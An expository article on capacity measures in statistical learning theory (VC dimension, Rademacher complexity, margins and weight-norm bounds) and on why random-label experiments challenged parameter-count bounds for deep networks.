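# Capacity in Statistical Learning Theory and Product-of-Norms Bounds on Neural Network Generalisation

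## How learning theory measures the size of a class of predictors

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from examples will do on new ones. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs by adjusting itself on ten thousand labelled photographs. Its makers can count its mistakes on those photographs, but they want to know how often it will be wrong on new ones. The theory provides upper bounds on this unknown error that hold with a probability the user sets. A typical bound adds the error on the training examples to a penalty for the *capacity* of the class of rules the program could have learned, meaning how well that class can fit arbitrary labels.

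Deep neural networks pass an input through a series of weight matrices, which often contain more adjustable numbers than there are training examples. By older measures of capacity, such networks should do badly on new data, yet many do well. One response is to measure a network's capacity by the size of its weights instead of their number. The resulting bounds take a norm of each layer's matrix (a single number for how large the matrix is) and multiply these norms across the layers.

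Statistical learning theory is decades older than deep learning. It began in Russia in the 1960s, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf recount in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), and spread widely in the 1990s with the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes of points with the widest gap it can find.

### Training error, test error and the gap

An example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input, such as a photograph, and its correct label. The theory assumes that the $n$ training examples are independent random draws from a probability distribution, and that this distribution stays the same between training and use. The distribution can have any shape, and the learner does not know it. The independence assumption can fail. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example of drug discovery, chemists know the usefulness of only a few compounds, which they picked by hand, so the labelled compounds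 do not represent the rest.

A *predictor* $f$ assigns a label to every input. Its *training error*, $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)$, is the fraction of the $n$ training examples that it mislabels. Its *test error*, $\mathrm{err}(f)$, is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. The test error cannot be computed exactly, but it can be estimated from examples kept out of training. The *generalisation gap* is the test error minus the training error.

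A predictor can have a small gap and still predict badly. On data that is half dogs, a rule that answers "cat" to everything errs about half the time on both the training set and new data, so its gap is close to zero. Bounds on the gap matter because they let a low training error count as evidence of a low error on new data.

### Why the guarantee must cover the whole class

For a single predictor, chosen before anyone looks at the data, the problem is easy. Each training example is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability $\mathrm{err}(f)$, and the training error is the average of $n$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far such an average can stray:

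$$\Pr\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)-\mathrm{err}(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the right-hand side is $2e^{-18}$, about three in a hundred million.

Learning violates the condition, because the learner picks the predictor after seeing the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme case. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label is $-1$ for inputs below one half and $+1$ for the rest. The learner returns a rule that memorises the label of every training input and predicts $+1$ for every other input. Its training error is zero, but its test error is one half, because new inputs are almost never in the training set and half of them have the label $-1$.

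Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it applies only to a rule fixed in advance, and the learner chose this rule using the same sample that was then used to score it. Similarly, if a million people each guess the outcomes of ten coin tosses, about a thousand of them will get every toss right by chance, so their record is no evidence that they can predict the tosses.

The standard remedy is to name, before the data arrive, the full set of predictors that the method could return. This set is the *hypothesis class*, written $F$ here. One then proves that training and test error are close for every member of $F$ at once:

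$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in F}|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)-\mathrm{err}(f)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le\delta,$$

where "sup" can be read as "the largest value over the class" and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the user will tolerate. This guarantee is *uniform convergence*. It holds for whichever predictor the learner picks and however the learner picks it, since no member of the class is an exception.

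Empirical risk minimisation means picking the predictor with the lowest training error. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded this part of the theory, showed that uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for this method's error to approach the lowest in the class as the amount of data grows. But a bound based on uniform convergence has to hold even for the worst predictor in the class. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf acknowledge, critics have long pointed out that sensible learning methods tend not to return the worst predictor.

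### A million predictors

When the class is finite the proof takes two lines. Suppose $F$ has $M$ members. For each one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a misleading training error to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so the probability that any member misleads is at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

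$$\sup_{f\in F}|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)-\mathrm{err}(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a class of $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ predictors and 10,000 examples, $\ln(2M)\approx 14.51$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)\approx 3.00$, so the bound on the gap between training and test error is $\sqrt{(14.51+3.00)/20{,}000}\approx 0.0296$. Whichever predictor the learner picks, its test error is within about three percentage points of its training error.

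The formula depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. It gives 0.014 for one predictor, 0.030 for a million and 0.035 for a billion, so going from a million to a billion adds only half a percentage point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets the logarithm as the length of the message needed to single out one member of the class. A rule with a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to fit them by luck.

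The rate improves when the learner returns a predictor with no training errors. A predictor whose test error exceeds $\varepsilon$ makes no errors on $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. By the union bound, the test error is then at most $(\ln M+\ln(1/\delta))/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which for the same million predictors is 0.0017. The rate is faster because the proof only has to rule out bad predictors that make no training errors, whereas the general bound limits the gap between training and test error in both directions for every predictor.

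The formula can also fail to help. Consider predictors that depend on 1,000 adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits. The class is finite, with $2^{32{,}000}$ members, so the theorem applies. For $n=10{,}000$ it gives a gap of at most 1.05. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this is true and worthless. A bound on an error rate that comes out at 1 or more is *vacuous*. The word is a technical one and implies no mistake in the proof. (A bound above the error rate of blind guessing is not much use either, but it does not strictly count as vacuous.)

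### Counting labellings instead of predictors

Most classes of interest are infinite, such as the class of straight lines in a plane, and a union bound over infinitely many predictors is infinite. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) avoids this problem by using the fact that many predictors behave identically on a fixed set of points. With two labels, $n$ points have at most $2^n$ labellings, and a given class may produce far fewer. The *growth function* of a class, $m(n)$, is the largest number of labellings it can produce on any $n$ points.

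In the simplest example, the inputs are numbers on a line, and each predictor has a cutoff, labelling inputs $+1$ up to the cutoff and $-1$ beyond it. There are infinitely many cutoffs, but they produce only $n+1$ labellings of $n$ distinct points, because the labelling depends only on how many points lie at or below the cutoff.

Replacing $M$ by the growth function takes some care, because the test error depends on what a predictor does everywhere and not just on the sample. The proof brings in a second, imaginary sample of $n$ examples, the *ghost sample*. If some predictor's training error is far from its test error, then its error rates on the two samples probably differ too. That difference depends only on $2n$ points, where the class has at most $m(2n)$ distinct behaviours, and the union bound goes through. For $n\ge 2/\varepsilon^2$ the result is

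$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in F}|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)-\mathrm{err}(f)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2n/8}.$$

For cutoffs on a line with $n = 10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, this limits the gap to 0.107. This guarantee is weak for such a simple class, mostly because the proof uses loose constants.

Whether such a bound shrinks with more data depends on how fast $m(n)$ grows, and here the possibilities are oddly limited. Say that a class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension* of the class, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. If the VC dimension is a finite number $v$, then the growth function satisfies

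$$m(n)\le\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{n}{i},$$

which beyond $n=v$ grows like a polynomial and no longer doubles with each new point. There is no intermediate regime.

The standard example is the class of straight lines in the plane, where a line labels the points on one side $+1$ and those on the other $-1$. Three points that form a triangle have eight possible labellings. In two of them, all the points share a label, and a line that passes to one side of the triangle produces these. In each of the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can separate it from them. Lines can therefore produce all eight labellings, which means they shatter the three points.

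For any four points in the plane, some labelling cannot be produced by a line. Either one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others (or on its edge), or the four form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. In the first case, the impossible labelling gives the inner point one label and the outer three the other. In the second, it gives the ends of one diagonal $+1$ and the ends of the other $-1$. A line that separated the two labels would have the inner point, or the point where the diagonals cross, on both of its sides, which is impossible. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) sketches the same argument for flat separating surfaces in $d$ dimensions, where Radon's theorem guarantees the shared point and the VC dimension is $d+1$.

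On 100 points, the formula above allows lines at most 166,751 labellings, out of roughly $10^{30}$ conceivable ones.

For a class of VC dimension $v$, the penalty in the bound is of order $\sqrt{(v\ln(n/v)+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$, so the bound becomes informative only when the number of examples is several times $v$. Ignoring constants, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the result as a relation among VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence. A lower VC dimension allows a smaller sample, better accuracy or higher confidence. The relation holds for every class with a given VC dimension, but its tightness for a particular class is a separate question. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) examines that question for classifiers with flat decision boundaries.

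The VC dimension of a class can differ from its number of parameters. The two are equal for classifiers that split the plane with a line, which have three coefficients and VC dimension three. But the predictors that label a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$ have one parameter, $a$, and infinite VC dimension, because we can produce any labelling of any number of suitably placed points by choosing $a$. For neural networks, the VC dimension does grow with the number of weights.

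### Correlation with random signs

The VC dimension takes no account of the data. It depends on the worst possible placement of points, whether or not the source ever produces them. *Rademacher complexity* uses the points that actually turn up. Take the $n$ training inputs, toss a fair coin for each to get a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$, and find the member of the class that agrees best with the signs. The average of that best agreement over all coin tosses is the complexity of the class on this sample:

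$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

Averaging over samples as well gives $\mathfrak R_n(F)$, written without the hat. Some authors put absolute value bars around the sum, which changes the constants but not the idea.

On two points on a line, cutoff rules can produce three labellings, reading left to right: $--$, $+-$ and $++$. The four possible patterns of random signs are equally likely. The class scores 1 on the three patterns that match a labelling. On the fourth, $-+$, it can get only one of the two points right, so it scores 0. The average score, 3/4, is the complexity. A single predictor would score 0 on average, since random signs are as likely to disagree with it as to agree, and a class that shatters the points would score 1. As $n$ grows, cutoff rules fit random signs less well, and at $n=10{,}000$ their complexity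 is about 0.016.

The bound applies to any *loss*, a score between 0 and 1 for how badly a predictor does on an example. Write $\ell\circ F$ for the class of losses that the predictors in $F$ incur. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\text{loss of }f]\le\text{average training loss of }f+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\ell\circ F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the complexity of the losses is half that of the $\pm1$ predictions, so the middle term equals $\mathfrak R_n(F)$. For cutoffs with $n=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the total penalty is $0.016+0.012=0.028$, about a quarter of what the 1971 theorem gives for the same class and data. For a class that shatters every sample, the middle term is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

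Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds of this type and showed how to compute them for classes built from simpler ones, including neural networks. The random signs again come from the ghost sample. Swapping an example with its ghost counterpart flips the sign of one term in the difference between the two error rates but leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore attach random signs to the terms without changing the probabilities, then treat the two samples separately, which gives the factor 2. The last term in the bound accounts for random variation in the sample. Replacing one example changes the largest gap in the class by at most $1/n$, so a theorem of McDiarmid bounds the probability that this gap is far above its average.

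This mathematics is now very secure. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote out the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their main addition was to state precisely the conditions that textbooks leave implicit for uncountably infinite classes, where the "largest gap" is not automatically a random variable.

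*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) explains that Rademacher complexity also gives a lower bound on the uniform convergence gap. If the complexity is large, then on a typical sample some predictor in the class has a large generalisation gap. A sharper proof can exclude it only by working with a smaller class. The complexity does not measure whether training would ever return that predictor.

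### Scores, margins and the ramp loss

For a problem with several classes, a network outputs one real number per class, called a *score*, and predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* on an example is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means the prediction is wrong. If a network gives a picture of a cat scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and $-1$ for horse, the margin is 0.5.

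Using margins, a bound can be smaller for predictors that classify the training examples confidently. For a threshold $\gamma>0$, the *ramp loss* replaces the count of mistakes. It is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least $\gamma$, and decreases linearly in between, so an example with margin 0.5 and $\gamma=2$ has ramp loss 0.75. The ramp loss is never smaller than the plain error, so an upper bound on the expected ramp loss is also an upper bound on the test error. It is never larger than the indicator that the margin is below $\gamma$, so the average ramp loss on the training set is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below $\gamma$.

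Unlike the plain error, the ramp has no sudden jump. Its slope is $1/\gamma$, so changing a score by a small amount $t$ changes the loss by at most $t/\gamma$, and the complexity of the losses is at most $1/\gamma$ times the complexity of the scores. For two classes, with a single score whose sign is the prediction, Tsilivis and Zou (2023), in *On the Generalization of Neural Networks*, give the resulting bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

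$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\text{average ramp loss of }f+\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the second term and enlarges the first. A predictor whose margin exceeds a large $\gamma$ on nearly all its training examples therefore has a good bound, however many parameters it has.

A margin is informative only relative to the complexity of the class. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no predictions, so the test error stays the same, but every margin becomes a hundred times larger and the ramp loss at any fixed $\gamma$ drops. The complexity term in the bound offsets this drop. To contain the rescaled predictor, the class must allow scores a hundred times larger, so its Rademacher complexity grows by the same factor and the ratio of complexity to margin is unchanged.

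If the data lie in a ball of radius $R$ and a linear classifier's separating surface must keep a distance $\rho$ from every point, the VC dimension is essentially at most $4R^2/\rho^2+1$. This bound depends on the ratio $R/\rho$ and not on the number of dimensions. With $R=1$ and $\rho=0.1$ it is 401, whether the data have a hundred dimensions or a million, although in a hundred dimensions the ordinary count of 101 is smaller and so gives the better bound.

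Margins in deep networks also need to be adjusted for the network's scale before they can be compared. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained a version of the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with labels assigned at random. The final raw margins looked much alike, although the network trained on random labels could not have learned anything that carries over to new pictures. When they divided the margins by a measure of each network's scale, the two distributions differed, and the random labels appeared as the harder problem. It is difficult to find the right measure of scale for a function made of many layers.

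### Networks and the size of a matrix

The network in most of these theorems is the plain layered kind:

$$f(x)=W_L\,\phi\big(W_{L-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x)\cdots)\big).$$

The input $x$ is a vector of length at most $B$. Each $W_j$ is a matrix of weights, and between matrices the function $\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately. In a ReLU network $\phi(z)=\max\{0,z\}$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The *depth* $L$ is the number of weight matrices. The *width* $h$ is the largest number of rows or columns in any of them, as in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017). A network with 784 input pixels, one intermediate layer of 1,000 units and ten output scores has $L=2$, $h=1{,}000$ and $P=794{,}000$ parameters.

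In a ReLU network, $\phi(2z)=2\phi(z)$, so doubling $W_1$ and halving $W_2$ leaves the function unchanged. It also leaves the product of the layers' norms unchanged, but generally changes their sum. Doubling all $L$ matrices multiplies every score by $2^L$, and the product of the norms grows by the same factor.

Three norms recur in the bounds. Take the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

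The *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Here the vector it stretches most is $(1,1)$, of length $\sqrt2$, which goes to $(3,9)$, of length $\sqrt{90}$, so the spectral norm is $\sqrt{45}\approx6.71$. The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here $\sqrt{9+16+25}\approx7.07$. The *(2,1) norm* is the sum of the lengths of the columns, here $5+5=10$. The bounds usually take the (2,1) norm of the transposed matrix, which is the sum of the lengths of the rows, here $3+\sqrt{41}\approx9.40$. Each row corresponds to one unit that the layer feeds.

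The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, which is never larger than the (2,1) norm. The three are close for a $2\times2$ matrix but can be very far apart for wide layers. The identity matrix of width 1,000, which leaves its input unchanged, has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm 31.6 and (2,1) norm 1,000. For ten such layers, the product of spectral norms is still 1, while the product of Frobenius norms is $10^{15}$. A statement about "the product of the norms" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which norm.

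The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For multiplication by a matrix, this factor is the spectral norm, by definition. For the ReLU it is 1, since clipping at zero never increases the distance between two numbers. Applying one function after another magnifies a change by at most the product of their factors, so the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. If $\Lambda$ is the network's Lipschitz constant and an example has margin $\gamma$, the prediction stays the same for every input within distance $\gamma/(\sqrt2\,\Lambda)$ of the example. Up to a constant factor, the ratio of margin to scale can therefore be read as a distance the example can move without changing its label.

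The product of the spectral norms is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and sometimes a loose one. Suppose $W_1$ doubles the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, while $W_2$ doubles the second and sets the first to zero. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. But the network outputs zero for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.

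## Counting parameters, and networks that fit random labels

Nobody would need to measure the size of a network's weights if counting them already gave a useful bound. For ReLU networks the count fixes the VC dimension almost exactly. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension $v(P,L)$ of any network with $P$ parameters and $L$ layers satisfies

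$$c\,PL\log(P/L)\;\le\; v(P,L)\;\le\; C\,PL\log P$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. The networks in the theorem have a single output, whose sign is the label, and their activation can be any function with a fixed number of straight pieces. Unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of parameters, the two sides agree up to a constant, so the order is $PL\log P$.

### Cutting up the space of weights

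The upper bound comes from counting regions in the space of weights, not the regions of input space on which a ReLU network is linear. For $n$ fixed inputs, we want to know how many different labellings the network produces as its $P$ weights vary.

The proof uses a bound on the number of sign patterns that a set of polynomials can produce. In one variable, $k$ polynomials of degree at most $d$ have at most $kd$ roots in total, ignoring any polynomial that is zero everywhere. These roots divide the line into at most $kd+1$ intervals, and no polynomial changes sign inside an interval. In $P$ variables, with $k\ge P$, the polynomials can produce at most $2(2ekd/P)^P$ sign patterns.

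We go through the network layer by layer. For each of the $n$ inputs, the number arriving at a first-layer unit is a linear function of the first-layer weights. The signs of these functions, over all units and inputs, cut weight space into regions. Within a region, whether a unit is on or off for a given input does not change. We can therefore replace each ReLU by zero or the identity, and the number arriving at a second-layer unit becomes one fixed polynomial of degree 2 in the weights. The signs of these polynomials cut the regions further, and the process repeats for the later layers. Within each final region the network's output is a polynomial of degree $L$, and we apply the sign-pattern fact once more.

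Let $P_i$ be the number of weights in layers 1 to $i$, all of which can appear in the polynomials at layer $i$. For ReLU networks and large enough $n$, the growth function then satisfies

$$m(n)\le(4enL)^{P_1+P_2+\cdots+P_L}.$$

The exponent is at most $PL$. A shattered set of $n$ points needs $2^n$ labellings, so $n$ is at most about $PL\log_2(4enL)$, and hence $O(PL\log P)$. The factor $L$ arises because weights near the input count once for every layer that follows them. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) reuses the same partition to work out how wide and deep a ReLU network must be to fit a given number of points with arbitrary labels.

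The matching lower bound comes from an artificial network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. For example, the binary weight 0.1011 stores the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1 for four inputs. The first layer selects a weight, and the later layers read one of its digits. With $s$ weights of $t$ digits each, such a network can produce every labelling of $st$ points. A deeper network can read more digits per weight, up to about $L\log(P/L)$.

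A sharper proof therefore cannot improve the general formula by more than a constant, though the VC dimension of a particular architecture may be lower. The lower bound also holds for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) shows this by setting the attention weights so that the position of interest attends only to itself, which leaves an ordinary ReLU network.

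### A five-layer network on MNIST

MNIST is a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Take a network with five weight matrices, a width of 1,024 and ten outputs. Ignoring biases (the constants added at each unit), it has

$$P=784\times1024+3\times1024^2+1024\times10=3{,}958{,}784$$

parameters. Since $\ln P\approx15.2$, the product $PL\ln P$ is about $3.0\times10^8$, roughly 5,000 times the number of training images. Ignoring constants and the remaining logarithm, the penalty in the bound is

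$$\sqrt{\frac{3.0\times10^8}{60{,}000}}\approx71.$$

The bound is vacuous by a wide margin, even with explicit constants. The explicit version of the upper bound gives a VC dimension of at most about $2.8\times10^8$, so bringing the square root down to 0.1 would take about thirty billion images.

None of this implies that the network will fail. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a *guarantee* covering every possible data distribution requires a class of limited capacity. A class of huge capacity can still do well on the distributions people care about.

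The VC dimension takes into account every setting of the weights, including those that store labels in their binary digits, but training might reach only a small, simple part of the class. In that case, the theory could still explain generalisation by using the capacity of the part that training can reach, called the network's *effective capacity*.

### Training on random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea by replacing the training labels with random ones and training the same networks in the same way. A procedure that reached only simple predictors should have failed to fit labels unrelated to the images. The article reappeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, with a survey of later work.

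On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, Zhang et al. (2017) trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks (they apply the same small filters across an image), and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. These networks have between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or 24 to 35 per training image. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, they trained the larger Inception V3.

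They also trained the networks with and without the usual forms of *regularisation*, which are changes to training meant to prevent overfitting: data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as crops), weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and dropout (ignoring random units at each step). The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Network | Labels | Regularisation | Training | Test |
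|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | crops, weight decay | 100.0 | 89.05 |
| | true | none | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| | random | none | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | crops, weight decay | 99.90 | 81.22 |
| | true | none | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| | random | none | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | true | weight decay | 100.0 | 53.35 |
| | true | none | 100.0 | 52.39 |
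| | random | none | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | true | weight decay | 99.80 | 50.39 |
| | true | none | 100.0 | 50.51 |
| | random | none | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| | true | none | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| | random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| | random | none | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was at chance level, 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues did not retune anything for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. When they randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

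They also trained networks on altered images, applying either one random permutation of the pixels to every image or a different one to each, or replacing the pixels with Gaussian noise. Training error still fell to zero, but they give no test accuracies for these runs. Inception began to fit the noise images sooner than random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images may be further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which would make them easier to memorise.

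Regularisation improved test accuracy (by 18 points on ImageNet), but the unregularised networks still did far better than chance. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, although AlexNet did not converge.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models generalise very well without regularisation. This overstates the performance of the fully connected networks, which fit all of the training images but classify about half of the test images correctly, a generalisation gap of close to 50 percentage points. Most norm-based theorems describe plain networks of this kind.

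A theorem in the same article shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. The network uses $d$ weights to project the points onto a line so that no two coincide. Each of its $n$ hidden units has a threshold just before one of the points and switches on beyond it. Each unit therefore affects only its own point and the later ones, so we can choose the $n$ output weights one at a time to fit each label exactly.

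Suppose the projected points are 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The output weights must be $2,-4,4$ to produce the labels $+1,+1,+1$, and $2,-8,16$ to produce $+1,-1,+1$. The network has the same number of weights in both cases, but the less regular labels need larger ones.

### What the experiment rules out

A bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and $n$, and holds for every data distribution, must also hold for random labels. Inception's gap on CIFAR-10 with random labels was 90 points, so the bound must be at least about 0.90. The bound has the same value for the true labels, where the gap was 14 points, so no refinement of the proof can bring it below about 0.90 there either.

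The argument applies to the VC dimension, and to effective capacity if that means every predictor the training procedure can reach on any data. It also applies to *uniform stability*, the most that replacing one training example can change the trained predictor's loss on any input, because this is a property of the training algorithm that doesn't depend on the labels. Rademacher complexity depends on the training inputs but not their labels, and it is close to its maximum for a class that can fit nearly every random labelling of those inputs. Zhao takes the result to mean that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalise.

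The argument does not apply to measures that depend on the learned weights, because training the same architecture on different labels produces different weights. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by qualifying their conclusion about the VC dimension with "unless we further restrict the network". They doubted that norms would help, but did not compute a norm-based bound for any of their networks.

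Their evidence on norms comes from a linear method on MNIST, where preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. This is weak evidence against norm-based bounds, because the two solutions act on different inputs and a norm limits complexity only in combination with the size of the inputs. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's scaled margins did differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones.

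### A retrospective and its critics

A decade later, the blogger LawrenceC argued in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) that the experiment ended optimism about explaining deep learning with generalisation bounds. One reader asked what results would have supported VC theory. The answer was that networks would have needed far more steps to fit random labels, perhaps a hundred times as many, or would have failed to fit them at all on datasets of the size where they generalise.

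The lack of a guarantee is not a prediction of failure, so LawrenceC's post goes too far in claiming that if the VC bounds were tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should do anything useful on new data. A norm-based bound uses whatever norm the trained weights have, and that norm can be small without weight decay. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data, with no penalty. The post therefore also goes too far when it concludes, from the fact that networks generalise with regularisation switched off, that bounds based on weight norms cannot explain generalisation.

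The sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, acknowledges that the 2016 results left room for bounds that depend on the trained network. It then discusses a later argument that uniform convergence itself can fail. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC gave more credit to the theory of very wide networks but still called the 2016 results "genuinely damning" for uniform convergence.

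Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, had already argued that generalisation did not need rethinking, because other models behave in the same way. A degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term fits simple patterns sensibly and can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still does reasonably well on new images. Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot explain this, but argues that bounds which favour some predictors over others in advance can.

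A commenter on the retrospective made a similar objection, noting that a standard 2014 textbook already covered *nonuniform learning*, which avoids the problem. In this approach, one divides the networks into nested classes, for instance those whose norm product is at most 1, at most 2, at most 4 and so on. One then proves a separate uniform convergence bound for each class, allowing the $k$-th a failure probability of $\delta/2^k$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. After training, one computes the network's norm product and uses the bound for the smallest class that contains the network.

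Choosing the class after training loosens the bound only slightly. A network with a norm product of a million falls in the 21st class, which adds $21\ln2\approx14.6$ to the $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the bound. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term of the one-sided Rademacher bound rises from 0.005 to 0.012. The rest of the bound depends on how quickly the capacity of these classes grows with the norm product.

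## How layer norms come to multiply in a proof

With a single layer, the norm product is just the length of one weight vector, and capacity grows in proportion to it. Consider the linear predictors $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le M$, on inputs of length at most $B$. For a given set of random signs, the predictor that agrees best with them has a weight vector of length $M$ pointing in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$. The Rademacher complexity is therefore

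$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n=\frac Mn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|.$$

The average length of a random vector is at most the square root of its average squared length. Multiplying out the square gives terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\,x_i\cdot x_j$. When $i\ne j$ these average to zero, because the product of two independent signs is as often $-1$ as $+1$. Only the $n$ terms $\|x_i\|^2\le B^2$ remain, so the average length is at most $B\sqrt n$, and

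$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The number of coordinates does not appear. With $M=B=1$ and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.01.

The bound is exact for two perpendicular inputs of length 1. Their signed sum has length $\sqrt2$ for every choice of signs, so the complexity is $M/\sqrt2$, which equals the bound. If the two inputs are identical instead, the sum has length 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the complexity is only $M/2$.

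In a margin bound, the complexity term becomes $2MB/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. If a linear classifier with $\|w\|=M$ gives a point a margin of $\gamma$, its separating surface is at distance $\rho=\gamma/M$ from that point, so the term equals $2B/(\rho\sqrt n)$. The ratio $B/\rho$ of data radius to distance also limits the VC dimension of linear classifiers with a wide gap.

### Bartlett's networks of small weights

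In the 1990s, the usual advice for neural networks was still based on the number of weights. *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...* (Bartlett, 1996) showed that a limit on the size of the weights could replace the limit on their number. The full journal version is *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998).

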